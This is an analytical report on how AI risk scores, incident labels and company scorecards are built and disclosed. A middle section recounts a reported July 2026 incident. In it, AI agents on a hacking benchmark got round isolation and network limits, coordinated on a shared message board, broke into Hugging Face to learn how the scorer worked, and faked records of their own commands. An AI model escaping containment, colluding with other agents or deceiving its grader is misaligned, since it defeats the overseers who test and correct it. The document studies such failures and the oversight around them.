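Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators publish this kind of context in an "audit card". The card covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. They also propose that evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

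Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine components to see how much of this evaluators already disclosed. They gave each component 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86. Thirteen reports gave no information about access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the auditors were chosen or paid. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that justified having no outside review would get full marks for review.

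The paper's table includes all nine scores for every report, so readers can check the averages. The scores for the reports by Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute both add up to 11, but the table gives an average of 1.22 for Apollo's report and 1.25 for the institute's, which should also be 1.22. The difference is too small to matter, but nobody could have noticed it from the averages alone. It is less clear where to draw the line between "minimal" and "comprehensive", and this matters more. A second team could test it by scoring the same 20 reports.

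Audit cards describe a whole evaluation. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard AI flaw report for single problems that outsiders find. It includes the system's version, a description of the flaw, the policy it violates, and separate fields for severity and prevalence. Separate fields are useful because a single combined rating might label both a rare flaw with terrible consequences and a common flaw with mild ones "medium", although a developer would probably treat them differently.

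### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has extended CVSS to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from March 2026, starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adds points for features of the agent that could make the flaw more dangerous. The rater gives ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and contact with other agents, a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. Then:

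uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it can be exploited, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The labels use the same cutoffs as CVSS.

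In one of OWASP's examples, an employee tampers with a database that a company's publicity agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal information. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06, which raises the score from Medium to High. Small changes in the rater's choices have large effects:

| Rater's choices | AIVSS | Label |
|---|---|---|
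| OWASP's own values | 8.9 | High |
| One factor scored 1 instead of 0.5 | 9.1 | Critical |
| Flaw treated as theoretical | 7.4 | High |
| Protections judged partial | 7.4 | High |
| Protections judged strong | 5.9 | Medium |

The mitigation factor affects the score most. The total before mitigation can't exceed 10, so a flaw with "strong" protections can't score above 6.7 and can never be rated High or Critical. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the risk, but the mitigation factor can push the result well below it. In another OWASP example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 gets an AIVSS score of 9.9, which strong protections would cut to 6.6. OWASP tells raters to assume weak protections unless they can demonstrate better ones. But the rater will often be the company that built the protections, so readers need to see which level of protection the rater chose and the evidence for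 it.

OWASP treats the single number as the main output and lets raters decide whether to record the components, whereas FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the vector too. OWASP's approach seems a step backwards, especially since its own advice depends on the components. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than just patching the flaw. A reader who sees only "7.1" can't tell whether this advice applies.

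OWASP's worked examples are better than its reporting rule because they include a reason for each value. In the publicity example, OWASP gives the agent 1 for self-modification because it changes its own "knowledge base context". Under the rubric, 1 is for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. A strict reader might choose 0.5 or 0, which would make the score 8.7 or 8.4 and leave the label at High.

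There seems to be no published test of whether different raters choose the same values. The three-point scale is simple, but raters still have to distinguish "limited" from "unconstrained", and CVSS users had trouble with similar distinctions. OWASP warns against treating the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 as meaningful, and calls its lowest mitigation value provisional. It still tells readers to act on differences that cross a label boundary, and in the publicity example, changing one factor by half a point is enough to change the label.

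### A public standard with hidden prompts

MLCommons, a consortium that runs benchmarks for the computing industry, publishes the standard behind its AILuminate benchmark, which launched in December 2024. The standard defines 12 categories of hazard and what makes a chatbot's answer a violation in each. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, but MLCommons uses a secret set for official grades, which run from Poor to Excellent.

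In version 1.0, most grades are relative to a reference system, so readers need to know how that system performed to interpret them. A chatbot is graded Good if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's. If the reference system violates the standard in 2% of its answers, Good covers rates from 1% to 3%. Excellent instead requires a rate below 0.1%, regardless of how the reference system performs.

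AILuminate keeps its test prompts hidden, so a developer can't easily tune a chatbot until it barely passes, the way bond arrangers could tune a deal with S&P's software. The developer knows only the standard, so they have to make the chatbot behave better across a whole category. AILuminate also gives every chatbot the same test, so its grades are easier to compare than success rates from different red teams.

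Outsiders can dispute only the public part of AILuminate. They can argue that a category is missing or that a definition is too lenient, but they can't check whether the secret prompts are a fair sample or whether the AI judges marked a particular answer correctly. If those judges favoured one company's style of answer, the public would have trouble finding out. MLCommons could let an independent auditor examine a sample of prompts and judgements without releasing them.

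### When an incident counts

With incidents, the label often determines whether anyone outside the company hears about the problem at all.

OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers countries a shared form. The OECD says its staff cut 88 possible criteria to 29. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type and severity of harm, and how the AI system was connected to it. Optional fields include the system's autonomy. Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting* notes that developers can also describe what they did to stop or prevent the harm. The OECD distinguishes hazards, which could have led to harm, from incidents, which did, and has two more severe categories, "serious incident" and "disaster".

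The EU and California use severity as a threshold for compulsory reporting:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| What qualifies | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; certain kinds of deception by a model |
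| Who receives the report | Regulators | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the Commission's 2025 draft guidance and reporting template cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, report under a different article of the EU AI Act. None of the four EU categories covers loss of control itself, so an escaped model would qualify only if it caused one of the listed harms.

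California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to PolicyRisk, the report must include the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reason is the most useful part for checking the label, but the public can't see it because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries.

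The public therefore relies mostly on journalists and voluntary disclosure. Ranking companies by their number of known incidents would partly measure how open they are, and can make the most open companies look the most dangerous. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence didn't mean they had none.

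The MIT AI Incident Tracker has the same problem. It takes reports from a public database of AI incidents, which draws heavily on the news, and uses a language model to score the harm in each incident under a published rubric. The model can sort far more incidents than a small team could read, and anyone can score a sample with the same rubric and compare results. Such a check should report kappa as well as the percentage of scores that agree, because most incidents cause no harm of most kinds, so a model that nearly always answered "none" would look accurate. Even when the model applies the rubric correctly, its score can misstate the harm, because first reports can be badly incomplete.

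### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that limit hacking in its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but many of them found ways around both restrictions, and some broke into Hugging Face.

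OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and called the findings preliminary. It described the incident as "unprecedented" and the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". A week later it added that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the break-in, but it didn't explain how it measured either.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR published the results on 26 August, and they changed the picture considerably:

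| Component | OpenAI on 21 July | METR on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 used a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Cooperation | Not mentioned | Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group |
| Motive | To get the test's answers | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
| Concealment | Not mentioned | About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands |

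Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. Using that flaw was impossible for many tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face partly in the hope of finding out how it worked. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

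A company that thinks its agents were stealing answers might guard the answers better, but that would do little about agents that already have the answers and try to deceive the grader. To deal with those, the company has to remove impossible tasks or train its models to stop and report when a task is impossible. It also has to be more suspicious of its own test results, which is awkward if it uses such tests to rate how dangerous its models are.

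OpenAI published a longer account on the same day as METR and accepted much of this. It acknowledged that most of the agents already had the right flag, and reported that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It still named looking up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident. The accounts differ in emphasis, and readers can see where because both explain the agents' reasoning and quote some of it.

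METR also found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the start of the attack quickly joined in. OpenAI quoted several agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and those quotations alone could make refusal seem common.

METR's evidence of concealment is less alarming than the 7% figure might suggest. All the faked records it found were small, obvious tests, and in every case it examined, the agents' written reasoning was about tricking the automated scorer, not people. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler fakes.

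### One incident, several severities

The break-in's severity label would depend on which component the rater cared about most. The known damage was fairly small. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and its own customers' data was unaffected. But the agents got administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, so they could have done much more damage. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended, although one of its internal teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May. A rater who looked only at damage might choose "moderate", while one who looked at access, coordination or slow detection could easily justify "critical".

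At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That is compatible with OpenAI calling the hack "unprecedented", because state officials were asking a narrower question, mostly about deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage.

The state's answer is less obvious for the law's deception category. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the deception category excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. One could argue that agents that faked records of their own commands were deceiving their developer. One could also argue that the fakes were small tests aimed at a scorer, and that the law requires the deception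 to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The official testified 16 days before METR published its evidence about the faked records. A sentence on why each category did or did not apply would have let the public see whether that evidence mattered.

OWASP's rubric would have been a poor fit for this incident for another reason. One of its ten factors is contact with other agents, and a rater who relied on OpenAI's intended design would have scored it 0, because the agents were supposed to be isolated. Correcting that score to 1 would add only about 0.3 points (3 × 0.1 × 0.97) for a flaw with a CVSS score of 7 that someone has shown to work. Contact with other agents let hundreds of them combine their efforts, but it would count for no more than any of the other nine factors.

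METR's report has gaps too, largely because of the terms OpenAI set. Its investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security failure or the company's own investigation. The period they studied ended on 13 July, before agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job", but had said little about OpenAI's failures as an organisation. Some of that information came from OpenAI, which disclosed the missed warning in May.

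OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR marked its paraphrases and stated that, except where noted, no other redaction was important to its conclusions. It disclosed that it had used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Few of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored included comparable disclosures.

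The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. In one case, the analysis failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The figures for scale are probably more reliable than the descriptions of motive, because METR could trace messages to particular agents, while judging motive meant interpreting long, obscure passages of reasoning.

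Some of METR's criticism led to changes before publication. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler, broader search. METR then expanded and revised its report. If METR had published after the first visit, outsiders could not have known what the sample left out.

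OpenAI has since tied an action to one of its severity levels. When its monitoring systems raise a "most severe" alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is clear, but it works only if the right alerts are labeled "most severe", so the definition of that level matters as much as the deadline.

The state's attorney general announced an investigation of the hack, and California sued OpenAI in November. Both actions hold companies accountable more strongly than a critical report does, but they began with facts that OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to disclose. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* suggested that the law should compel companies to accept investigators when an incident exceeds a set severity level. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges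 independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. METR could not run the main model in this case because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

A compulsory rule would still depend on how lawmakers defined severity. Under SB 53's current definition, the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered an investigation, at least as the state reads the law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, treats how far a risk has materialised as a separate design choice and discusses near misses as well as actual harm. A threshold based on what the agents gained access to, rather than how many people they hurt, would have covered the break-in on the day it happened.

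## Scorecards of AI companies that publish every indicator

Several groups rate whole AI companies instead of single models or incidents. They publish what they measure and much of their evidence, not just a severity label, and some also publish the score and weight for every indicator. The companies can see all this and dispute it, so scorecards are a good way to test whether publishing the components settles disagreements.

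### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the documents in which 12 developers explain how they will manage severe risks. The team works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. It scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, the team published quotations from the framework, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement. This is the fullest of the five levels of disclosure.

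Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. SaferAI deliberately chose such a demanding standard that a company that copied the best passage any of the 12 had written for each criterion would still score only 54%. In an earlier scorecard by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which measured companies against 42 recommended policies, the top score was 82%. Such percentages therefore mean little to readers who haven't seen the rubric.

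Anthropic's total can be traced up from a single criterion, whether the company has an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. It lost marks because the framework doesn't make clear whether this person takes the risky decisions or independently checks them. Five other criteria cover advice and challenge to management, and Anthropic scored 10%, 50%, 25%, 75% and 0% on those. The average of the six is 39%. SaferAI then combines that with Anthropic's scores for decision-making (44%), audit (50%), oversight (50%), culture (63%) and transparency (72%):

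governance = 0.25 × 44 + 0.20 × 39 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.10 × 63 + 0.05 × 72 ≈ 49%

Governance is one of four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

A reader might think that an officer who approves deployments can't also be an independent check on them, and give Anthropic 0% for that criterion. This would cost the company only about 0.6 points overall, and it would stay ahead of OpenAI. The choice of weights matters more. Someone who thinks governance promises are easy to write and hard to verify might cut their weight to 10% and give the other dimensions 30% each:

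| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| Total with equal weights | 34% | 33% |
| Total with governance at 10% | 31% | 33% |

OpenAI now comes first, although no fact about either company has changed. The two would tie if governance were weighted at slightly under 20%. Stelling and colleagues used their own judgement of what matters to weight individual criteria, much as FIRST's committee did for CVSS.

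Readers can also find arithmetic errors in the published scores. For safeguards against loss of control, SaferAI lists weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, but the subtotals for all 12 companies fit weights of 30%, 40% and 20%, which add up to only 90%. NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere each have a subtotal of 15% for their risk indicators, although none of the scores it is based on is above 10%. Neither problem changes any company's total by more than about half a point.

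SaferAI also helped to write one of the frameworks it rated, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third. It disclosed this and published its reasons for each of G42's scores. Those reasons may be honest and still favour G42, because people who help to write a framework probably include what they think a good one should contain. A better check would be for someone with no ties to G42 to score its framework again alongside several others. SaferAI gives no figure for inter-rater agreement, because one researcher scored each dimension first and others reviewed the results. By contrast, two analysts in the STREAM comparison scored most of the tests separately before settling their differences.

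### Contesting a score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. Its 100 indicators are worth one point each and cover topics from training data to whistleblower protection.

Two members of the team scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Wan and colleagues don't give a kappa, but it can be estimated from the average company score at this stage, which was about 31 out of 100. Two people who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time, so kappa was roughly 0.75. Agreement was good, probably because many of the questions are narrow. Scorers have less room to disagree about whether a company names its computing provider than about whether it has addressed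 a risk "partially" (25% on SaferAI's scale) or "moderately" (50%).

The team then sent each company its scores with the reasons for them and gave it a week to reply. Many companies responded with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.71 points. The Israeli company AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), all ten companies replied and eight contested some of their scores.

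Wan and colleagues don't report how many scores companies contested or how many objections the team rejected, so the 2025 figures don't show how often objections succeeded. The figures also don't separate points a company gained by pointing to a page the scorers had missed from points it gained by publishing something new. The public benefits from both, but only the first corrects a mistake in the rating. A few scores changed because the team applied a criterion more consistently.

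Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that component scores help resolve disagreements, because a company told only that it scored 31 out of 100 would not have known which document to send.

Letting companies contest their scores works less well when they don't take part. In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and only 7 agreed, down from 14 the year before. The team gathered the information for 6 others itself, and all 13 could comment on their scores.

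Scores in the latest edition are also hard to compare with earlier ones. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, which Wan and colleagues describe as a loss of progress, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only 9 were unchanged. Some existing indicators had become stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The index also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI scored only 14. Changes in what individual companies disclose are better evidence of decline. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

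### A panel that keeps its grades private

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and gave it to seven experts, who assigned letter grades in six domains. Not every expert graded every domain, and each could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged the grades and published the evidence, but kept individual grades confidential. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

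A reader can therefore study the same file as the panel and still not know which indicator lowered a company's grade. The institute doesn't publish the spread between graders either, so a C could mean that four experts all gave a C, or that two gave an A and two gave an F.

This also makes bias harder to detect. One of the seven experts leads Encode, whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework in February. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest, and a critic of a company can grade it fairly. But outsiders can't check whether any expert consistently graded one company more harshly or leniently. The institute could publish the range of grades for each domain without saying who gave each one.

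The institute uses SaferAI's indicators to assess safety frameworks, but its own panel does the scoring. SaferAI had scored Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), partly because Meta described concrete threat scenarios while Google relied on discretionary wording. The institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The panel may have weighted the indicators differently or read the same passages differently, and both companies had also published newer frameworks by then. Readers can't tell which explanation is right because the institute doesn't publish its panel's scores for each indicator.

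### Better companies or better documents

A company can raise its score on these scorecards without becoming safer. SaferAI credits a company for its promises, whether or not it keeps them. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also earn marks for setting a capability threshold that is too high to catch anything. The Transparency Index measures only disclosure, and sometimes gives a point to a company that says it doesn't have a figure and names the supplier that does.

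The AI Safety Index comes closest to measuring results, because one of its domains covers benchmark performance and real incidents. Of the eight companies in both the summer 2026 edition and the previous one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), only Meta improved its overall score, from 1.10 to 1.32 on a scale where a C is worth 2. Its grades rose for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, but not for existential safety or for current harms, which is the domain about results. This pattern is consistent with Meta having written better documents, though the higher grades may also reflect real improvements in how it tests its models.

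Small changes in this index mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, but between the two scores the institute had added a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

Scores can also move because the scorers change their minds. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces SaferAI's mid-2025 scores, in which OpenAI got 10% for explaining why it had left some risks out of its framework. In the later study it got 50%, yet Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during their analysis. Someone who saw only OpenAI's risk identification score rise from 27% to 32% would probably have credited the company for the increase.

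Component scores are more useful for spotting when a company weakens a promise. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google wrote that its safety case for a model "will be updated" as it learned more about the threats. In version 3.0, it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary" and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered the relevant scores and published both wordings side by side, but Google still uses the vaguer name in version 3.1. Public criticism has not stopped companies from weakening larger promises either. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the AI Safety Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

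### What evidence can't settle

Companies can correct a scorecard when the dispute is about a fact, such as whether a document exists or a sum is right. Disputes about wording are harder to settle, but a clearer rubric can help, as with the stricter indicator on capabilities. When a company objects to the priorities behind the scorecard, more evidence about the company doesn't help.

SaferAI scores "we may" lower than "we will" because an outsider can't hold a company to a "may". A company could answer that nobody yet knows which safeguards will work, and that a rigid promise might commit it to the wrong ones. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but they don't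 think it suits one meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. A company could therefore accept that every quotation SaferAI collected is accurate and still reject its score.

The Transparency Index gives every indicator equal weight, which is itself a choice about weighting. Disclosing how much water a company used in training counts as much as disclosing the results of its risk tests. How a company acquires its data is worth 12 points, and accountability is worth 3. One of the AI Safety Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that opposes the prohibition can't improve its score on this indicator by submitting more documents.

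Some companies object to being scored. One told the Transparency Index's team that it was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses. That is hard to believe, since the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

Companies have some influence over the indicators between editions. After talking to them, the Transparency Index's team stopped asking about every source of training data and asked only for the five largest of each kind. That probably made the index fairer, but also made the new scores harder to compare with the old ones.

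Scorecards could make disputes over weights easier to examine by letting readers choose their own weights. The Leverhulme Centre has already published a spreadsheet that let readers change a company's scores and see how the totals changed. With SaferAI's scores, whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks first depends on how the four dimensions are weighted. No weighting puts any of the other ten companies first, because each scores lower than Anthropic on all four dimensions or lower than OpenAI on all four.

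## Ratings produced by AI systems

People produced most of the ratings in the cases so far, but AI systems are taking over some of the work. A language model already scores the harm in the MIT tracker's incidents, and AI judges grade chatbots for AILuminate. A model can write component scores and reasons for every case at little cost. Whether these are worth publishing depends on how accurate they are and how well they reflect the way the model reached its rating.

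### Scoring bug reports

Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested whether language models could score such reports with CVSS. They used 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Huntr publishes the CVSS vector that the company and the researcher agree on. Eight models scored the reports under up to four prompts. Some prompts included a worked example, and some asked the model to reason through the metrics step by step.

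The best combinations of model and prompt gave the right severity label to 119 of the 240 reports (49.58%). A rater who answered "Medium" every time would have got 94 right (39.17%). Further training on other bug reports raised one small model to 56.25%, but the team chose that training set-up based on its results on the same 240 reports, which inflates its score.

Most of the wrong scores were too high. Every combination scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and the worst did so for 91%. At least one combination was roughly balanced, since it also scored 47.9% too low. When the prompt included an example, no model gave a Low to more than one of the 25 reports that deserved it. A company that relied on these scores would treat many flaws as urgent when they could wait.

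Feng and colleagues read the models' reasons for four reports closely and found three misreadings:

- **Possible harm counted as demonstrated harm.** One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the report mentioned that an attacker could use this to plant login keys. The agreed vector lists no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself disclosed nothing. Every model that gave a usable rating put confidentiality at High.
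- **Severe damage counted as a change of scope.** FIRST's own documents include a Microsoft Word flaw that can compromise every system file without crossing a security boundary, so its scope is unchanged. All eight models answered "changed".
- **Missing information counted as the worst case.** Models often remarked that a report was incomplete and then gave it a higher score.

Researchers usually earn more for severe flaws, so they have a reason to describe the worst that could happen, and the models seem to have based their ratings on those descriptions. But four reports are a small sample for explaining errors on 240. The third habit isn't always a mistake, because FIRST's user guide tells raters to assume a "reasonable worst case" for library code, which other programs can use in many ways.

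Even the strongest models in the main test, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, were also well behind those of late 2026. Feng and colleagues tried newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports, so the 49.58% figure is poor evidence of how well a current model would do.

### One report with four scores

One of those four reports describes a website that lets a user change an account's e-mail address without entering the password. It has two published ratings, and Opus 5.5 rated it twice:

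| Rating | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on Huntr | 8.1 | High |
| Opus 5.5, original report | 6.1 | Medium |
| Opus 5.5, structured version | 4.2 | Medium |
| NVD | 3.5 | Low |

The ratings differ mainly over what happens after the address changes. Someone who controls the new address could request a password reset and take over the account. The reporter never claimed this, but Opus 5.5 inferred it from the original text and rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity High. The Huntr rating also accounts for the takeover.

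For the structured version, another copy of the model sorted the report into fields without seeing either published rating. Separate fields held what the attacker gains directly, what the demonstration showed, and what the reporter claimed. The rater was not supposed to score the reporter's claims. Given this version, Opus 5.5 still mentioned a possible takeover but rated both kinds of harm Low.

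The result also depended on how the converting model worded the fields. An earlier structured version explicitly stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, and Opus 5.5 scored it 2.4. A company that publishes only the final vector would leave out a step that can move the score by almost two points.

At least one other component of the rating must also have changed, in a way that raised the score. If the flaw doesn't affect availability and the scope stays unchanged, the CVSS formula gives an impact of 5.18 when confidentiality and integrity are both High, and 2.51 when both are Low. Those two changes alone should have lowered the score by about 2.7 points, but it fell by only 1.9. Anyone with both full vectors can see what else changed.

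These results don't show which score is right. CVSS doesn't define how far a rater should follow a chain of consequences, and a takeover is an obvious next step for an attacker. The two published ratings differed on three of the four reports, so a model that matched one perfectly would still be counted wrong on those three when judged against the other. People also apply CVSS inconsistently, which limits how much any such test can show about a model's mistakes.

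### Wrong sums and wrong components

A reader who has the vector can correct some errors by recalculating the score. In the main test, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both gave a score of 9.8 to a vector with the most severe value for all eight metrics, including a changed scope. The correct score is 10.0, because the formula yields 10.7 and scores are capped at 10.0. The same vector with the scope unchanged yields 9.8, the score that NVD gave the Webmin flaw. DeepSeek-R1 used a value supposedly recalled from the official calculator, and Llama used an invented numerical weight for scope.

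Both scores are Critical, so this error would have done little harm, but the same error near a threshold could change the label. Feng and colleagues recommend asking the model only for the vector and having ordinary software calculate the score. This also removes one chance for the model to adjust the rating, because the components determine it.

A correct sum is no help if the components are wrong. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, asked six models to choose the eight CVSS metrics for more than 31,000 vulnerabilities from their short official descriptions. GPT-5 did best overall:

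| Metric | GPT-5 correct | Always choosing the commonest value |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Attack vector | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Attack complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |
| Privileges required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% |

GPT-5's average accuracy per metric is 79%, but this doesn't show how much better it does than a rater who always gives the same answer. Always answering "low" for attack complexity would be almost as accurate as GPT-5. GPT-5 improves far more on a constant answer for integrity, even though its accuracy there is lower. A whole vector is also much harder to get right than a single metric. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight metrics right only about 15% of the time. The errors probably cluster in the difficult cases, which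 would make the true figure higher.

Using more models improves accuracy only slightly. All six gave the wrong value for availability in 28.7% of cases, and software that combined their answers raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point over GPT-5 alone. Agreement between several AI raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right. However, "wrong" here means different from the published record, which has mistakes of its own, so it would be sensible for a person to check the cases where all six models differ from it.

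Jafarikhah and colleagues found that the models were much more accurate when given a vulnerability's CVE number, because they could recall the published vector instead of working one out. A rating recalled this way would not be an independent check on the published one. Anyone who publishes an AI rating should therefore also publish what information the model had.

### Whether evidence helps people check

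If AI raters often make mistakes, people need to check their ratings. In *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built EAVA, a system that chooses values for CVSS metrics and gives its evidence and reasoning for each. Eight security practitioners checked its work on 40 vulnerabilities, making 320 separate judgements. They saw EAVA's value, its evidence, the original report and the CVSS rules, and then chose a value themselves.

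EAVA was right in 284 cases, and the participants rated the evidence as useful in 275 of them. In the 36 cases where EAVA was wrong, the participants chose the right value 12 times. Pan and colleagues conclude from those 12 that people are unlikely to be misled. That seems too optimistic, because the participants did not choose the right value in the other 24.

The 24 failures look less serious on inspection, because in 18 of them the public information did not determine a single answer or NVD's value may have been wrong. One of the disputed flaws lets an attacker read and change files through a malicious ZIP archive. NVD rated the harm to availability High, although the report describes no such harm, and both EAVA and a commercial database chose None.

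The study can't show whether the evidence improved anyone's judgement, because no group worked without it. People might have corrected more than 12 of the errors if they had never seen EAVA's answer. A simple way to find out would be to give half the participants only the proposed value, or only the report.

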